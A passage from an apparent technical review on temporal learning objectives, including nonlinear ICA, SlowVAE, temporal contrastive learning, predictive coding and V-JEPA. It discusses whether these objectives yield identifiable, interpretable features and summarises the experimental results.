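The unknown function $f$ stretches space in the same way in every segment, so its contributions to the two log-densities cancel, leaving one linear equation per segment. These equations determine every $q(s_i)$ if the sources' $\lambda_i$ vary independently enough of one another. The features are then a linear mixture of the $q(s_i)$, which linear ICA can separate.

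The result is $q(s_i)$, not $s_i$. If $q$ is a square or an absolute value, the feature indicates a source's magnitude but not its sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign is recoverable in principle for such sources, but warn that the procedure may be very hard to carry out.

In simulations with 20 sources, TCL recovered the $q(s_i)$ reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while linear ICA, a kernel method based on autocorrelations and a static autoencoder all failed. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained TCL on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine people at rest. In separate sessions, the same people saw, heard or felt stimuli, and a classifier identified the kind of stimulation more accurately from the TCL features than from the other methods' features. Most of the TCL features had spatial patterns resembling known brain networks, which is modest evidence that people can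 make sense of the features.

### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

Sources whose distribution never changes may still be recoverable from the way each value depends on the one before. Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, train a network to distinguish successive data points $(x_t, x_{t-1})$ from pairs $(x_t, x_{t^*})$, in which $t^*$ is a random time. In this method, permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), the network must base its decision on a sum

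$$r = \sum_i \psi_i\big(h_i(x_t),\, h_i(x_{t-1})\big),$$

so each feature is compared only with its own past. For independent sources, the log-odds that a pair is real are also a sum of this kind, with one term per source. If a feature mixed two sources, the correct log-odds would generally contain products of different features, which the sum doesn't allow.

Gaussian sources with equal autocorrelations are again the exception. Their log-odds depend only on the lengths of the vectors $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$ and on their dot product, and a rotation changes none of these. The proof therefore requires that the mixed derivative

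$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(s_t, s_{t-1})}{\partial s_t\, \partial s_{t-1}}$$

is never zero for any source and doesn't split into a function of $s_t$ times the same function of $s_{t-1}$. For a Gaussian source it is constant, so it does split. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) finds a flaw in the original wording of the second condition and corrects it.

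Under these conditions, each PCL feature is an invertible function of one source, even if all the sources have identical statistics. For Gaussian sources, a linear mixture remains, and separating it requires the sources to have different autocorrelations.

### Time as one auxiliary variable among many

Hyvärinen and colleagues show that both methods use the same principle. Let $u$ be any observed variable that influences the sources but leaves them independent of one another once its value is known:

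$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, u).$$

A network learns to distinguish true pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs with a randomly chosen $u$. If $u$ is the previous data point, this is essentially PCL. If $u$ is the time or the segment number, the method uses changing distributions, as TCL does.

The main condition is that $u$ changes the sources' distributions in enough different ways. For $n$ sources, there must be $2n+1$ values of $u$ at which the slopes and curvatures of the log-densities differ in linearly independent ways, so ten sources need at least 21 values. Each feature then recovers one source up to an invertible function. If $u$ only changes the mean or variance of Gaussian sources, the condition fails, and the theory guarantees only a linear mixture of functions of the sources.

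The auxiliary variable in this theorem could also be a class label or the sound that accompanies an image, since nothing in the theorem is specific to time. Time has a practical advantage over labels because it comes with every recording, whereas someone has to supply the labels.

### Sparse jumps between frames

In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt and colleagues use a property that they observed in videos: from one frame to the next, most things barely change, and a few change a lot. In their model, the factors start out Gaussian, and each one then moves according to

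$$p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t-1,i}) \propto \exp\!\big(-\lambda\, |z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\big).$$

The steps are Gaussian when $\alpha = 2$ and Laplace-distributed when $\alpha = 1$. A smaller $\alpha$ means more steps close to zero and a heavier tail of rare large jumps.

Their theorem requires $\alpha < 2$. A model's latent variables are then the true factors, up to their order and signs, if the model has the correct $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, never maps two different settings of the factors to the same image, and generates pairs of frames with exactly the same distribution as the real process.

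For example, if an object moves one unit horizontally, the step is $(1, 0)$ in the true coordinates, and the sum of $|\Delta z_i|^\alpha$ is 1 for every $\alpha$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same step is $(0.71, 0.71)$. With $\alpha = 2$ the sum is still 1, so the rotated model fits equally well and a Gaussian slowness penalty can't distinguish it from the true one. With $\alpha = 1$ the sum is 1.41, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 1.68, so the rotated model assigns too little probability to steps along the true axes and cannot match the data. The factors don't need different speeds, because the model uses the same $\lambda$ for all of them.

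SlowVAE is a variational autoencoder that approximates this model with $\alpha = 1$. It reconstructs both frames of a pair, keeps the features of the first frame close to a standard Gaussian, and penalises the absolute difference between the features of the two frames. The encoder processes each frame separately, so the trained network also works on single images.

### How well SlowVAE recovers known factors

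To check the assumption, Klindt and colleagues measured how object outlines change between frames, using 234,652 pairs from YouTube videos and 82,506 from street scenes with pedestrians. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was between 0.44 and 0.69 for horizontal position, vertical position and area. These values support the sparse model and fall outside PCL's proof, which covers only $\alpha > 1$. The same data contradict another assumption of the theorem, because an object's position and apparent size often change together when it moves.

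They then trained SlowVAE on five standard image collections with known factors. The images are unordered, so they had to construct the pairs. In the "sparse" pairs, each factor moves by a Laplace-distributed step. In the "random" pairs, a random number of factors jump to arbitrary new values, which violates SlowVAE's assumptions. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores, multiplied by 100. β-VAE is a static method, while Ada-GVAE learns from pairs that share some factors but doesn't assume small steps.

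| Dataset | β-VAE (static) | SlowVAE, random pairs | SlowVAE, sparse pairs | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 18.6 | 50.0 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| Cars3D | 22.5 | 48.9 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| SmallNORB | 28.0 | 28.8 | 42.7 | 33.8 |
| Shapes3D | 58.8 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 94.6 |
| MPI3D | 19.5 | 29.9 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

With sparse pairs, SlowVAE beats the static method, β-VAE, on all five datasets, by 15 to 47 points. But the size of the gain depends on the measure. On Cars3D, the mutual information gap, which is high when only one feature is informative about each factor, is only slightly higher for SlowVAE (9.7) than for β-VAE (8.8). β-VAE was also trained without information about which images belong together. Ada-GVAE was trained with this kind of information and did better than SlowVAE on three of the five datasets, so much of the benefit may come from the pairing itself. However, the β-VAE and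 Ada-GVAE scores come from an earlier study that tuned them for each dataset, while SlowVAE used the same settings throughout.

Klindt and colleagues isolated the effect of sparseness by replacing the Laplace steps with a Gaussian version that resembles SFA. On dSprites with sparse pairs, the mean DCI score fell from 65.4 to 22.9 at the best of six penalty strengths. The theory predicts this large drop, but the steps in these pairs were Laplace-distributed by design.

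Results with natural motion are less clear. In Natural Sprites, simple shapes move and grow the way objects did in the YouTube videos. With continuous positions and sizes, SlowVAE had an MCC of 49.1 (again multiplied by 100), compared with 48.4 for Ada-GVAE and 51.7 for PCL. All three methods performed rather poorly.

The most natural test set, KITTI Masks, consists of pedestrians' silhouettes from real street videos:

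| Method | MCC, frames 0.05 s apart | MCC, frames 0.15 s apart |
|---|---|---|
| PCL | 52.6 | 58.5 |
| Ada-GVAE | 62.6 | 67.6 |
| SlowVAE | 66.1 | 79.6 |
| Gaussian version, best penalty strength | 63.1 | 78.2 |

The time gaps are averages. At the longer gap, SlowVAE clearly beats the other two published methods, but it is only 1.4 points ahead of the Gaussian version, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 6 for both. The Gaussian version's score is inflated because its penalty strength was chosen after the fact as the best of six. Even so, the evidence that sparseness improves on ordinary slowness comes mainly from artificial pairs and Natural Sprites, with very little from real silhouettes. All four methods train on pairs, so the table doesn't show how well a static method would have done.

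### Factors that influence one another

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these theorems. Klindt and colleagues tested how much it matters by combining the horizontal movement from one clip with the vertical movement from another, which removes the dependence between factors but leaves each factor's jumps unchanged. SlowVAE's MCC fell from 52.6 to 49.9 on the version of Natural Sprites with discrete positions and rose from 49.1 to 52.9 on the continuous version, though the rise was not statistically significant. Dependence had no consistent effect, but the scores were so low that there was little disentanglement for it to reduce.

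Other methods explicitly allow the hidden factors to depend on each other. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Orthogonality to Dependency*, consider several sensors that record the same person. In their example, insulin concentration affects blood pressure and heart rate, so a method that forces the shared factor and the sensor-specific factors to be unrelated will mix them up. Their model lets the shared factors influence the specific ones. They prove that the shared factors are identifiable as a group, meaning that the estimated group contains all the information in the true group and nothing else. For the sensor-specific factors, they prove the stronger result that each estimated variable matches one true factor.

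The weaker guarantee has limited use for interpretability, because each feature within the group may still be an arbitrary mixture. Cai and colleagues report better performance on tasks such as recognising human activities, but their training loss uses the labels for these tasks. The gain is therefore evidence that their method is useful, but it doesn't show what a purely temporal objective achieves.

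Interventions give causal methods stronger guarantees. CITRIS, which Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from sequences in which someone acts on the system, for example by switching a light on. Factors may influence one another from one step to the next, and a single factor may have several dimensions. Training requires knowing which factors each intervention targets, but not the factors' values. CITRIS then recovers the part of each factor that the interventions affect. The known targets are a weak form of labelling, so CITRIS is only partly a temporal objective.

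### From identifiable to interpretable

A theorem of this kind guarantees that features match the sources of an assumed model if training finds the exact optimum. Practical training may not reach it, and a lower loss need not mean better features. Klindt and colleagues demonstrate this with two factors, multiplying the second by a number $\kappa$ before training SlowVAE on the data. When $\kappa$ was below 0.4, the encoder stopped representing the second factor. The loss kept improving while the MCC fell. A different type of network, which optimises the likelihood directly, recovered both factors. The assumption that $f$ is invertible also fails in real scenes whenever one object hides another.

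Even an exactly recovered source may be of no interest. When Hyvärinen and Morioka trained TCL to tell apart the segments of all their brain recordings at once, the features mainly picked up technical differences between sessions and people. These differences are real and help to predict the segment, so the objective favours features that detect them. They therefore gave each recording its own classifier, which required knowing which differences were artefacts.

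People may also divide a scene differently from the model. When a pedestrian walks towards a camera, the silhouette grows and usually shifts vertically. A viewer would describe this as one change, in distance, but KITTI Masks has separate factors for size and vertical position. A feature that tracked distance would get a lower MCC than two features for size and vertical position, because the MCC measures agreement with the quantities that researchers chose to record, and the street videos' annotations don't include depth. Many people would still find the distance feature easier to understand.

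Orientation in dSprites is a similar case. The labels cover a full turn, but a square looks the same after every 90 degrees, an ellipse after every 180, and a heart only after 360. SlowVAE's orientation feature rises and falls in step with these symmetries. It is faithful to the images, but a person has to know the shape to interpret its value, and the MCC for orientation is low because the feature doesn't rise steadily with the label.

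High scores also need caution, since Joshi and colleagues found that the MCC can be nearly perfect even when an encoder hasn't separated correlated factors. This problem doesn't seem to explain the best results on KITTI Masks. In the SlowVAE model that Klindt and colleagues show, the three matched features have correlations of 0.95, 0.81 and 0.95 with vertical position, horizontal position and size, respectively. Each feature has a correlation of no more than 0.10 with the other two factors.

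People may not be able to see this benefit in the images a model produces. Klindt and colleagues varied one feature at a time in a SlowVAE and a static β-VAE, both trained on the pedestrian silhouettes, and saw no significant difference between the two models' images. They could see a difference only when they plotted the features against the known positions and sizes. This was an informal inspection, not a user study, but it suggests that someone without those labels would have had little reason to find the temporal model easier to understand.

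## Contrastive learning across time

In permutation-contrastive learning, a network classifies two moments as consecutive or not. Most later methods give the network the harder task of finding a moment's true neighbour among many decoys. The usual loss for this is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Like slow feature analysis, these methods train the model itself.

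### One training step

A training step starts from one moment $x$, the anchor. Its partner $x^+$ is a moment close to it in time, and the decoys $x^-_1, \dots, x^-_{N-1}$ are moments from elsewhere in the data. The network computes features for all of them, and a function $s$ scores how similar the anchor's features are to those of each candidate. A common choice for $s$ is the cosine similarity divided by a small constant, the temperature. The loss is

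$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,\,x^+)}}{e^{s(x,\,x^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} e^{s(x,\,x^-_j)}} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the true partner. If the partner scores 3 and three decoys score 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. Gradient descent raises the partner's score and lowers the decoys' scores, pushing hardest on the decoys that look most like the partner. In this example, it pushes the first decoy's score down almost three times as hard as either of the others.

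Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best possible score is, up to a constant,

$$s(x, x^+) = \log \frac{p(x^+ \mid x)}{p(x^+)} ,$$

where the denominator is the distribution that the decoys come from. A property that neighbouring moments share makes the numerator large. If the decoys share it too, the denominator grows by the same factor and the property no longer helps. InfoNCE therefore favours what neighbouring moments have in common and the decoys lack, so the choice of decoys decides what the network learns.

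### A ball in front of a background

In a hypothetical collection of clips, a ball moves in front of a background that differs from clip to clip but never changes within one. Each anchor has 256 candidates (its partner and 255 decoys), and the temperature is 0.1.

If the decoys come from other clips, the network can reach a low loss by encoding only the background. The partner has the same background as the anchor, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the score is 10. If the 255 decoys have backgrounds with a similarity of about 0 to the anchor's, the loss is $\log(1 + 255/e^{10})$, or about 0.01 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Encoding the ball as well could lower the loss by at most that 0.01 nats, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to encode it.

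If the decoys come from the same clip, all 256 candidates have the anchor's background. A network that encodes only the background scores them equally, and its loss is $\log 256$, about 5.5 nats, which is no better than guessing. To improve, it must encode the ball's position, the only thing that changes during the clip but differs little between neighbouring frames. If the position narrows the choice to four equally likely frames, the loss falls to $\log 4$, about 1.4 nats.

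### Phonemes and speakers

Speech contains the same two kinds of information. The speaker stays the same throughout a recording, while the phones (individual speech sounds) change several times a second. Van den Oord and colleagues trained contrastive predictive coding (CPC) on 100 hours of English audiobooks with 251 speakers. An encoder turns every 10 milliseconds of sound into a vector, and a recurrent network summarises the vectors so far. CPC is trained to use this summary to pick out the true vector at each of the next 12 steps.

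A linear probe on the summaries then identified the phone, out of 41, with 64.6% accuracy. The same network with random weights reached 27.6%, MFCCs (a standard hand-designed description of short stretches of sound) 39.7%, and a network trained on the phone labels 74.6%. For speakers, CPC reached 97.4%, compared with 17.6% for MFCCs and 98.5% for supervised training. No baseline was trained with a static objective, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain comes from using time.

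How far ahead the network predicts strongly affects phone accuracy. When it predicted only two steps ahead, accuracy was 28.5%, barely better than with random weights. Sounds 20 milliseconds apart share so many low-level details that the network can match them without recognising the phone.

Van den Oord and colleagues also varied the decoys:

| Source of the decoys | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers, including the current sequence | 64.6% |
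| Same speaker, including the current sequence | 65.5% |
| Mixed speakers, without the current sequence | 57.3% |
| Same speaker, without the current sequence | 64.6% |
| Current sequence only | 65.2% |

The two rows that exclude decoys from the current sequence give the cleanest comparison. In both, every decoy comes from a different stretch of speech, but the network can rule out decoys by voice only when speakers are mixed. Phone accuracy is 7.3 points lower with mixed speakers. This matches the background example, though the effect is much milder, since most of the phone information can still be recovered with the probe. Adding some decoys from the current sequence removes the drop in accuracy.

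### Game states in Atari

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, tested temporal contrast on data with known factors. They used the source code of 22 Atari games to work out where the console's memory holds quantities such as the player's position, the score and the number of lives. They then trained linear probes to predict these quantities from 256 learned features. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect probe.

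ST-DIM applies InfoNCE to small regions of the screen. It trains the features of each region to match those of the same region in the next frame, and the features of the whole frame to match those of every region in the next frame. The negative examples are frames from other moments in the same episode or from other episodes.

| Training | Mean F1, all variables | F1, position of small objects |
|---|---|---|
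| None (random weights) | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| VAE (static) | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Predicting the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| CPC | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.66 |

All three temporal objectives clearly beat the static one, but that baseline is weak, since the VAE does worse than an untrained network. A VAE is also trained to reconstruct every pixel, so leaving out a ball that covers only a few of them barely raises its loss. A static contrastive method, such as one that matches two crops of the same frame, would have been a fairer comparison, but Anand and colleagues didn't include one.

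The game *Boxing* shows how temporal contrast can fail. The screen displays a clock, which barely changes between successive frames but differs between most other pairs of frames. A network can therefore match successive frames using the clock alone, without encoding the boxers. CPC had an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 for the player's horizontal position, for which even the static VAE reached 0.33. ST-DIM reached 0.92 for the clock and 0.56 for the position. A version that compared only whole frames scored just 0.13 for the position, so ST-DIM's advantage comes from comparing regions. Most regions don't contain the clock, so the network has to use other features to match them.

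### Neural recordings

Neuroscientists use the same loss to analyse recordings of many neurons at once. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) presents CEBRA, which compresses the neurons' activity at each moment into a few features, called an embedding. The user chooses what makes two moments partners. CEBRA-Time pairs moments that are close in time, while CEBRA-Behaviour pairs moments with similar labels, such as the animal's position. Only CEBRA-Time has a temporal objective in the sense used here.

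The main test used recordings from the hippocampus of rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. CEBRA-Behaviour was trained with position and direction labels, and a decoder predicted the rat's position from its embedding with a median error of 5.8 cm. With shuffled labels, the error was 44.7 cm. This much-cited result shows the benefit of training with labels rather than of learning from time.

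CEBRA-Time was not given the rat's position, yet its embedding formed a loop that traced the rat's path along the track and back. A topological analysis, which counts the holes in a cloud of points, confirmed that the loop was a ring. Decoding from CEBRA-Time was also significantly more accurate than decoding from three static methods, principal component analysis and the visualisation methods t-SNE and UMAP. These methods differ from CEBRA in many ways besides ignoring time, so the size of the advantage is only weak evidence about the objective. The ring is stronger evidence for interpretability, because a person can recognise the track in it. But this interpretation depends on the shape of the whole embedding, and no single coordinate represents the rat's position.

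### Slow nuisances

The background example suggests a general objection to temporal matching: it favours whatever is most stable in a recording, which is often of no interest. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) tested this with short videos of a single dot moving around a square. It used joint-embedding prediction, the approach behind the video model V-JEPA, in which a network predicts the features of the next frame instead of its pixels. In this test, the network also received the dot's next movement as an input. One version used InfoNCE with decoys from other videos. Another used VICReg, which has no decoys and instead requires features to vary across videos and to be uncorrelated.

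Sobal and colleagues added noise to the background. When the noise changed with every frame, a linear probe could still find the dot. When each video had its own fixed noise pattern, both versions failed, although the researchers tried 100 settings for each type and level of noise. A network that predicted pixels coped with fixed noise unless the noise was much brighter than the dot. The problem is therefore specific to temporal objectives that match features.

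VICReg's failure shows that the problem does not depend on decoys. If the features copy some of the fixed noise, they never change within a video, so predicting the next frame's features is trivial. Because the noise is random, the features also vary across videos and are uncorrelated with one another. Every term of the loss is then zero, even though the features don't encode the dot.

A second experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. The first moved according to known actions, the second moved unpredictably and the third stayed still within each video. The table gives the probe's error in locating each dot, in units of the square's side:

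| Training | Controlled dot | Unpredictable dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Predicting pixels | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Both feature-matching methods locate the stationary dot and largely miss the controlled one. VICReg does worse on the controlled dot than an untrained network.

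These are toy videos, but researchers have found a similar bias in real ones. Contrastive training commonly treats two clips from the same video as a match and clips from other videos as non-matches. *Dual Contrastive Learning for Spatio-temporal Representation* (2022) found that this is nearly equivalent to matching a video with a single still frame from it, which contains no motion. Standard benchmarks can hide this bias because static cues can be enough for a good score. In *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (2020), a network trained on only three frames per video recognises the actions in one popular dataset with 85% accuracy.

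### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to take decoys from the same video instead of from other videos. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the moving-dot experiment and added a second one with videos of a real pendulum. The probe did little better than guessing when the fixed noise was strong and the decoys came from other videos, but with decoys from the same video it was about as accurate as a network trained directly on the true positions. For the pendulum, they allowed only two features and plotted them against each other. Decoys from other videos produced a separate cluster for each video, while decoys from the same video produced a ring on which the pendulum's angle changed smoothly.

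The remedy works less well if the noise changes slowly during a video. The error was highest when the noise persisted for about as long as the video, because the noise then helps distinguish frames of the same video. Longer videos reduced this peak but never eliminated it. Each video must also show a wide range of states. If the system returns to an earlier state, as a swinging pendulum does, the loss pushes apart the features of two frames that show the same thing.

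In Gulati and Nemenman's information-based description of the two designs, InfoNCE with decoys from the same moment in other videos measures what the features predict beyond the time of the frame. With decoys from the same video, it measures what they predict beyond the identity of the video. The clock in *Boxing* shows why neither design is enough. Decoys from the same round each show a different time on the clock, so the clock remains a shortcut. Decoys from the same moment in other rounds would all show the same time if the rounds started together, which would remove that shortcut, but any constant difference between rounds would then become one.

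A second remedy is inverse dynamics, in which the network infers the action taken between two successive frames from their features. The features must therefore represent whatever the action affects. In the three-dot experiment, a network trained this way located the controlled dot well but not the stationary one, which no action affects. *H-JEPA* (2026) combines inverse dynamics with feature prediction. It also points out a gap in the argument of Sobal and colleagues, who showed that a useless encoder can reach zero loss but not that training favors it over a useful one. The appendix of *H-JEPA* strengthens the argument on this point but acknowledges that its results don't separate the background from a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan.

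Other methods change the images. *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (2021) pastes the same moving foreground onto different backgrounds and treats the results as positive pairs, so the model can't use the background to match them. This requires a way to find the foreground and assumes that the background is unimportant.

All these remedies require someone to decide what counts as a nuisance. In speech, the voice is a nuisance for recognising phones but is needed for recognising speakers. In text, the feature for "this passage is about genetics" stays constant through a whole passage, so decoys from the same passage would not train a network to learn it. A contrastive loss meant to bring out such topics in a language model's features needs decoys from other texts, which is the same choice that causes the problem with fixed backgrounds.

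### Decodable factors and readable features

Nearly all the scores above come from probes, so they show that a factor is decodable but not that any single feature tracks it. InfoNCE itself gives little reason to expect such a feature. CPC and ST-DIM score similarity with a learned matrix $W$. In ST-DIM's comparison of regions, for example, the score for features $\phi$ is $\phi(x)^\top W \phi(x^+)$. Mixing the features with any invertible matrix $A$ leaves the score unchanged if $W$ changes to match:

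$$(A\phi(x))^\top \, \big(A^{-\top} W A^{-1}\big) \, (A\phi(x^+)) = \phi(x)^\top W \phi(x^+) .$$

The loss is therefore the same for clean features as for a thorough mixture of them, and a linear probe performs equally well on both. Cosine similarity allows fewer such mixtures, but rotations still leave it unchanged. Permutation-contrastive learning avoids this ambiguity by comparing each feature only with its own past.

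Anand and colleagues say that they measure only whether linear probes can recover the factors, not disentanglement. In CPC, accuracy at classifying phones rose from 64.6% with a linear probe to 72.5% with a probe that had one hidden layer, so some of the phone information isn't linearly accessible. Van den Oord and colleagues show image patches that strongly activate individual neurons, but these come from a version of CPC that predicts neighbouring parts of a still image. For CEBRA-Behaviour, *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) notes that the theory guarantees recovery only up to a linear or affine transformation, which again allows individual features to mix factors.

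A probe finds a direction for each factor, and a direction is also a latent feature. But finding it requires labels, so a probe doesn't help someone who doesn't already know which factors to look for.

An extension of CEBRA makes embeddings easier to interpret without requiring each feature to have its own meaning. Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025), in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, estimate which recorded neurons depend on which hidden factors. Suppose the recording is $x = g(z)$, where $z$ are the factors, and the embedding recovers them up to an unknown invertible matrix, so that $f(x) = Lz$. By the chain rule, the matrices of derivatives satisfy

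$$J_f \, J_g = L .$$

The entries of $J_g$ measure how strongly each neuron responds to each factor. Training penalises large derivatives in $f$, which tends to make the encoder less sensitive to irrelevant variation in the input. The pseudo-inverse of $J_f$ then approximates $J_g L^{-1}$, which is the desired map $J_g$ with its columns mixed by $L^{-1}$.

If $L$ mixed all the factors, a neuron that responds only to position would seem to respond to everything. The method therefore divides the embedding into groups and trains each with its own auxiliary variable, such as position. Factors then mix only within their group, so the map can still show that a neuron is unrelated to every factor in a given group. On synthetic data with known connections, the method identified those connections more accurately than earlier attribution methods. It allows readable statements about groups of features,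 such as "these neurons depend on position", but closeness in time is not enough to separate the groups.

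## Predictive coding and prediction in latent space

Contrastive training teaches a network to recognise a moment's true neighbour among decoys, but a network can also predict the missing moment directly. People use the term "predictive coding" for three different things besides contrastive predictive coding. The oldest is a 1999 theory of the visual cortex, in which each level of processing passes on only what the level above failed to predict. The second is forecasting the next frame of a video, as PredNet does (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016, *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*). The third is predicting the features of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, as V-JEPA does (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*).

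| | What it predicts | Where it computes the error | Why a constant output fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical theory | Activity one level below, for the same image | At every level | The lowest level must match the image |
| PredNet | The next frame | At every layer, but the best forecasters trained on the pixel error alone | The next frame is fixed data |
| V-JEPA | Features of hidden parts of a clip | In feature space | A slowly changing copy of the network supplies the targets |

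### Prediction errors in the visual cortex

In the cortical theory, feedback connections carry predictions down the hierarchy and feedforward connections carry the errors up. The first level describes an image $I$ by activities $r$ and predicts it as $f(Ur)$, where the columns of $U$ are learned patterns. The second level in turn predicts $r$ by $r_{td}$. For each image, the network adjusts its activities to reduce

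$$E = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\|I - f(Ur)\|^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}\,\|r - r_{td}\|^2$$

plus penalties on large activities and weights. Over many images, it adjusts the patterns to reduce the same quantity. If $r$ were the same for every image, the second term could vanish, but the first would stay large.

In the original simulations, the model learned from patches of five natural photographs. Its first-level patterns resembled edges and bars, and its second-level patterns resembled combinations of these. People can easily name such features. But the simulations used still images and left out an optional part of the model that predicts over time. The objective was therefore static, so these results are not evidence that temporal objectives produce interpretable features.

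The units that carry the errors are harder to name. Of the 32 error units, 28 responded to a short bar but stopped responding when the bar extended beyond their own part of the image. Edges in natural images tend to continue, so the second level can predict the middle of a long bar from its surroundings. After the modellers removed the feedback, only 5 units still behaved this way. Such a unit signals an edge that its surroundings did not predict, and someone looking only at the edges that activate it would miss the role of the surroundings. Some dictionaries for language models similarly separate the predictable part of an activation from the novel part.

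### Forecasting the next frame

PredNet borrows the passing on of errors. At each layer $l$, a recurrent unit, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, produces a prediction $\hat A_l$ of the layer's input $A_l$. The layer separates the positive and negative errors,

$$E_l = \big[\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_l - \hat A_l)\,;\ \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A_l - A_l)\,\big],$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolution of $E_l$ then becomes the input to the next layer. The lowest input, $A_0$, is the video frame itself, and the training loss is a weighted sum of the errors at all layers.

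Only the lowest layer has a target that training can't change. The network computes the higher targets with learned weights, so it could reduce the higher errors by making those targets zero. Lotter and colleagues got the best forecasts when they gave the pixel error a weight of 1 and all other errors a weight of 0. Equal weights made the forecasts considerably worse. PredNet passes errors up the hierarchy as in the cortical theory, but the version that forecasts best is trained with an ordinary next-frame objective.

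In principle, forecasting favours information about the world that helps predict its future. The network can represent two histories identically if they lead to the same futures with the same probabilities, but otherwise it needs to tell them apart. To predict a turning head, the network needs the current angle and the speed of rotation, whereas a strict slowness objective would discard the angle because it keeps changing. Noise that differs in every frame helps with neither objective.

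Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on 16,000 sequences of computer-generated faces turning at constant speeds. They used linear regression to decode the known factors used to generate the sequences from the network's hidden units. Decoding was generally more accurate than from an untrained network, and the largest gain was for the speed at which a face turned to the side. A network that processes frames one at a time could not represent this speed, because a single frame doesn't reveal it.

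In a second test, a linear classifier identified 25 new faces in 56 orientations, using the features that PredNet computed from a single image. The classifier was more accurate with these features than with those of two autoencoders trained on the same frames as separate images. This is close to a comparison of temporal and static objectives on the same data, although the networks also differed in architecture.

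PredNet also learned from about seven hours of mostly motorway driving. With only 1,000 labelled examples, a linear readout of its features explained 74% of the variance in the steering angle. With 25,000 examples, the mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees. A network that others had trained directly on 396,000 labelled examples had an error of about 4, but it received only one frame at a time. A version of PredNet with a small loss on the higher layers was better at recognising faces and worse at estimating steering angles. All these readouts combined many units, so they don't show that any single unit tracked the angle or the speed.

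Forecasting pixels also rewards models for capturing unnecessary detail. Suppose a frame of 100 by 100 pixels shows a ball that covers 50 pixels in front of a textured wall. A forecast that misplaces the ball gets about 100 pixels wrong, while one that replaces the texture with an even grey gets 9,950 wrong. If the errors per pixel are similar in size, the loss gives about a hundred times as much weight to the texture as to the ball's movement. The texture helps to predict future pixels, but not what will happen in the scene.

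### Predicting features instead of pixels

Bardes and colleagues argue that a network predicting features can avoid this cost, because the target itself may leave out irrelevant or unpredictable detail. V-JEPA divides a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, into small blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. Training hides about 90% of these blocks. The hidden regions stay in the same place throughout the clip, since otherwise the network could fill them in from neighbouring frames. An encoder $E$ processes the visible part $x$, and a predictor $P$ receives the positions $\Delta_y$ of the hidden part $y$ and estimates its features. The loss is

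$$\big\|\,P(E(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\bar E(y)\big)\big\|_1 .$$

Here $\bar E$ is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the encoder's weights. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the target as fixed when it updates the encoder.

An encoder that gave the same output for every video would make prediction trivial, even with the two safeguards, because the copy would eventually give that output too. The safeguards therefore depend on how training proceeds, since this solution would still minimize the loss. Bardes and colleagues consider a single feature with target $Y$. An ideal predictor outputs the median of $Y$ given $E(x)$, and the remaining loss is the average distance of $Y$ from that median. While the target is fixed, the encoder can reduce this distance only by capturing more information about the hidden part. The argument requires the predictor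 to adapt faster than the encoder, and they offer it as a hypothesis about why the slow average works.

A low loss can therefore mean that the targets have become easy to predict, so it does not by itself show that the features are good. It also does not rule out the problem described earlier for contrastive learning and other feature prediction, which is that fixed backgrounds are easy to match.

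*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same method to over a million hours of video. A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, adds a loss at the visible positions. *Human-JEPA* (2026) attributes V-JEPA 2.1's detailed features for individual image regions to this loss.

To compare prediction targets, Bardes and colleagues trained two networks of the same size on the same videos with the same masks, one to predict pixels and the other to predict features. They then trained a small readout on each.

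| Test | Pixel target | Feature target |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 (human actions) | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Something-Something-v2 (movements of objects) | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet (objects in photographs) | 73.3% | 74.8% |

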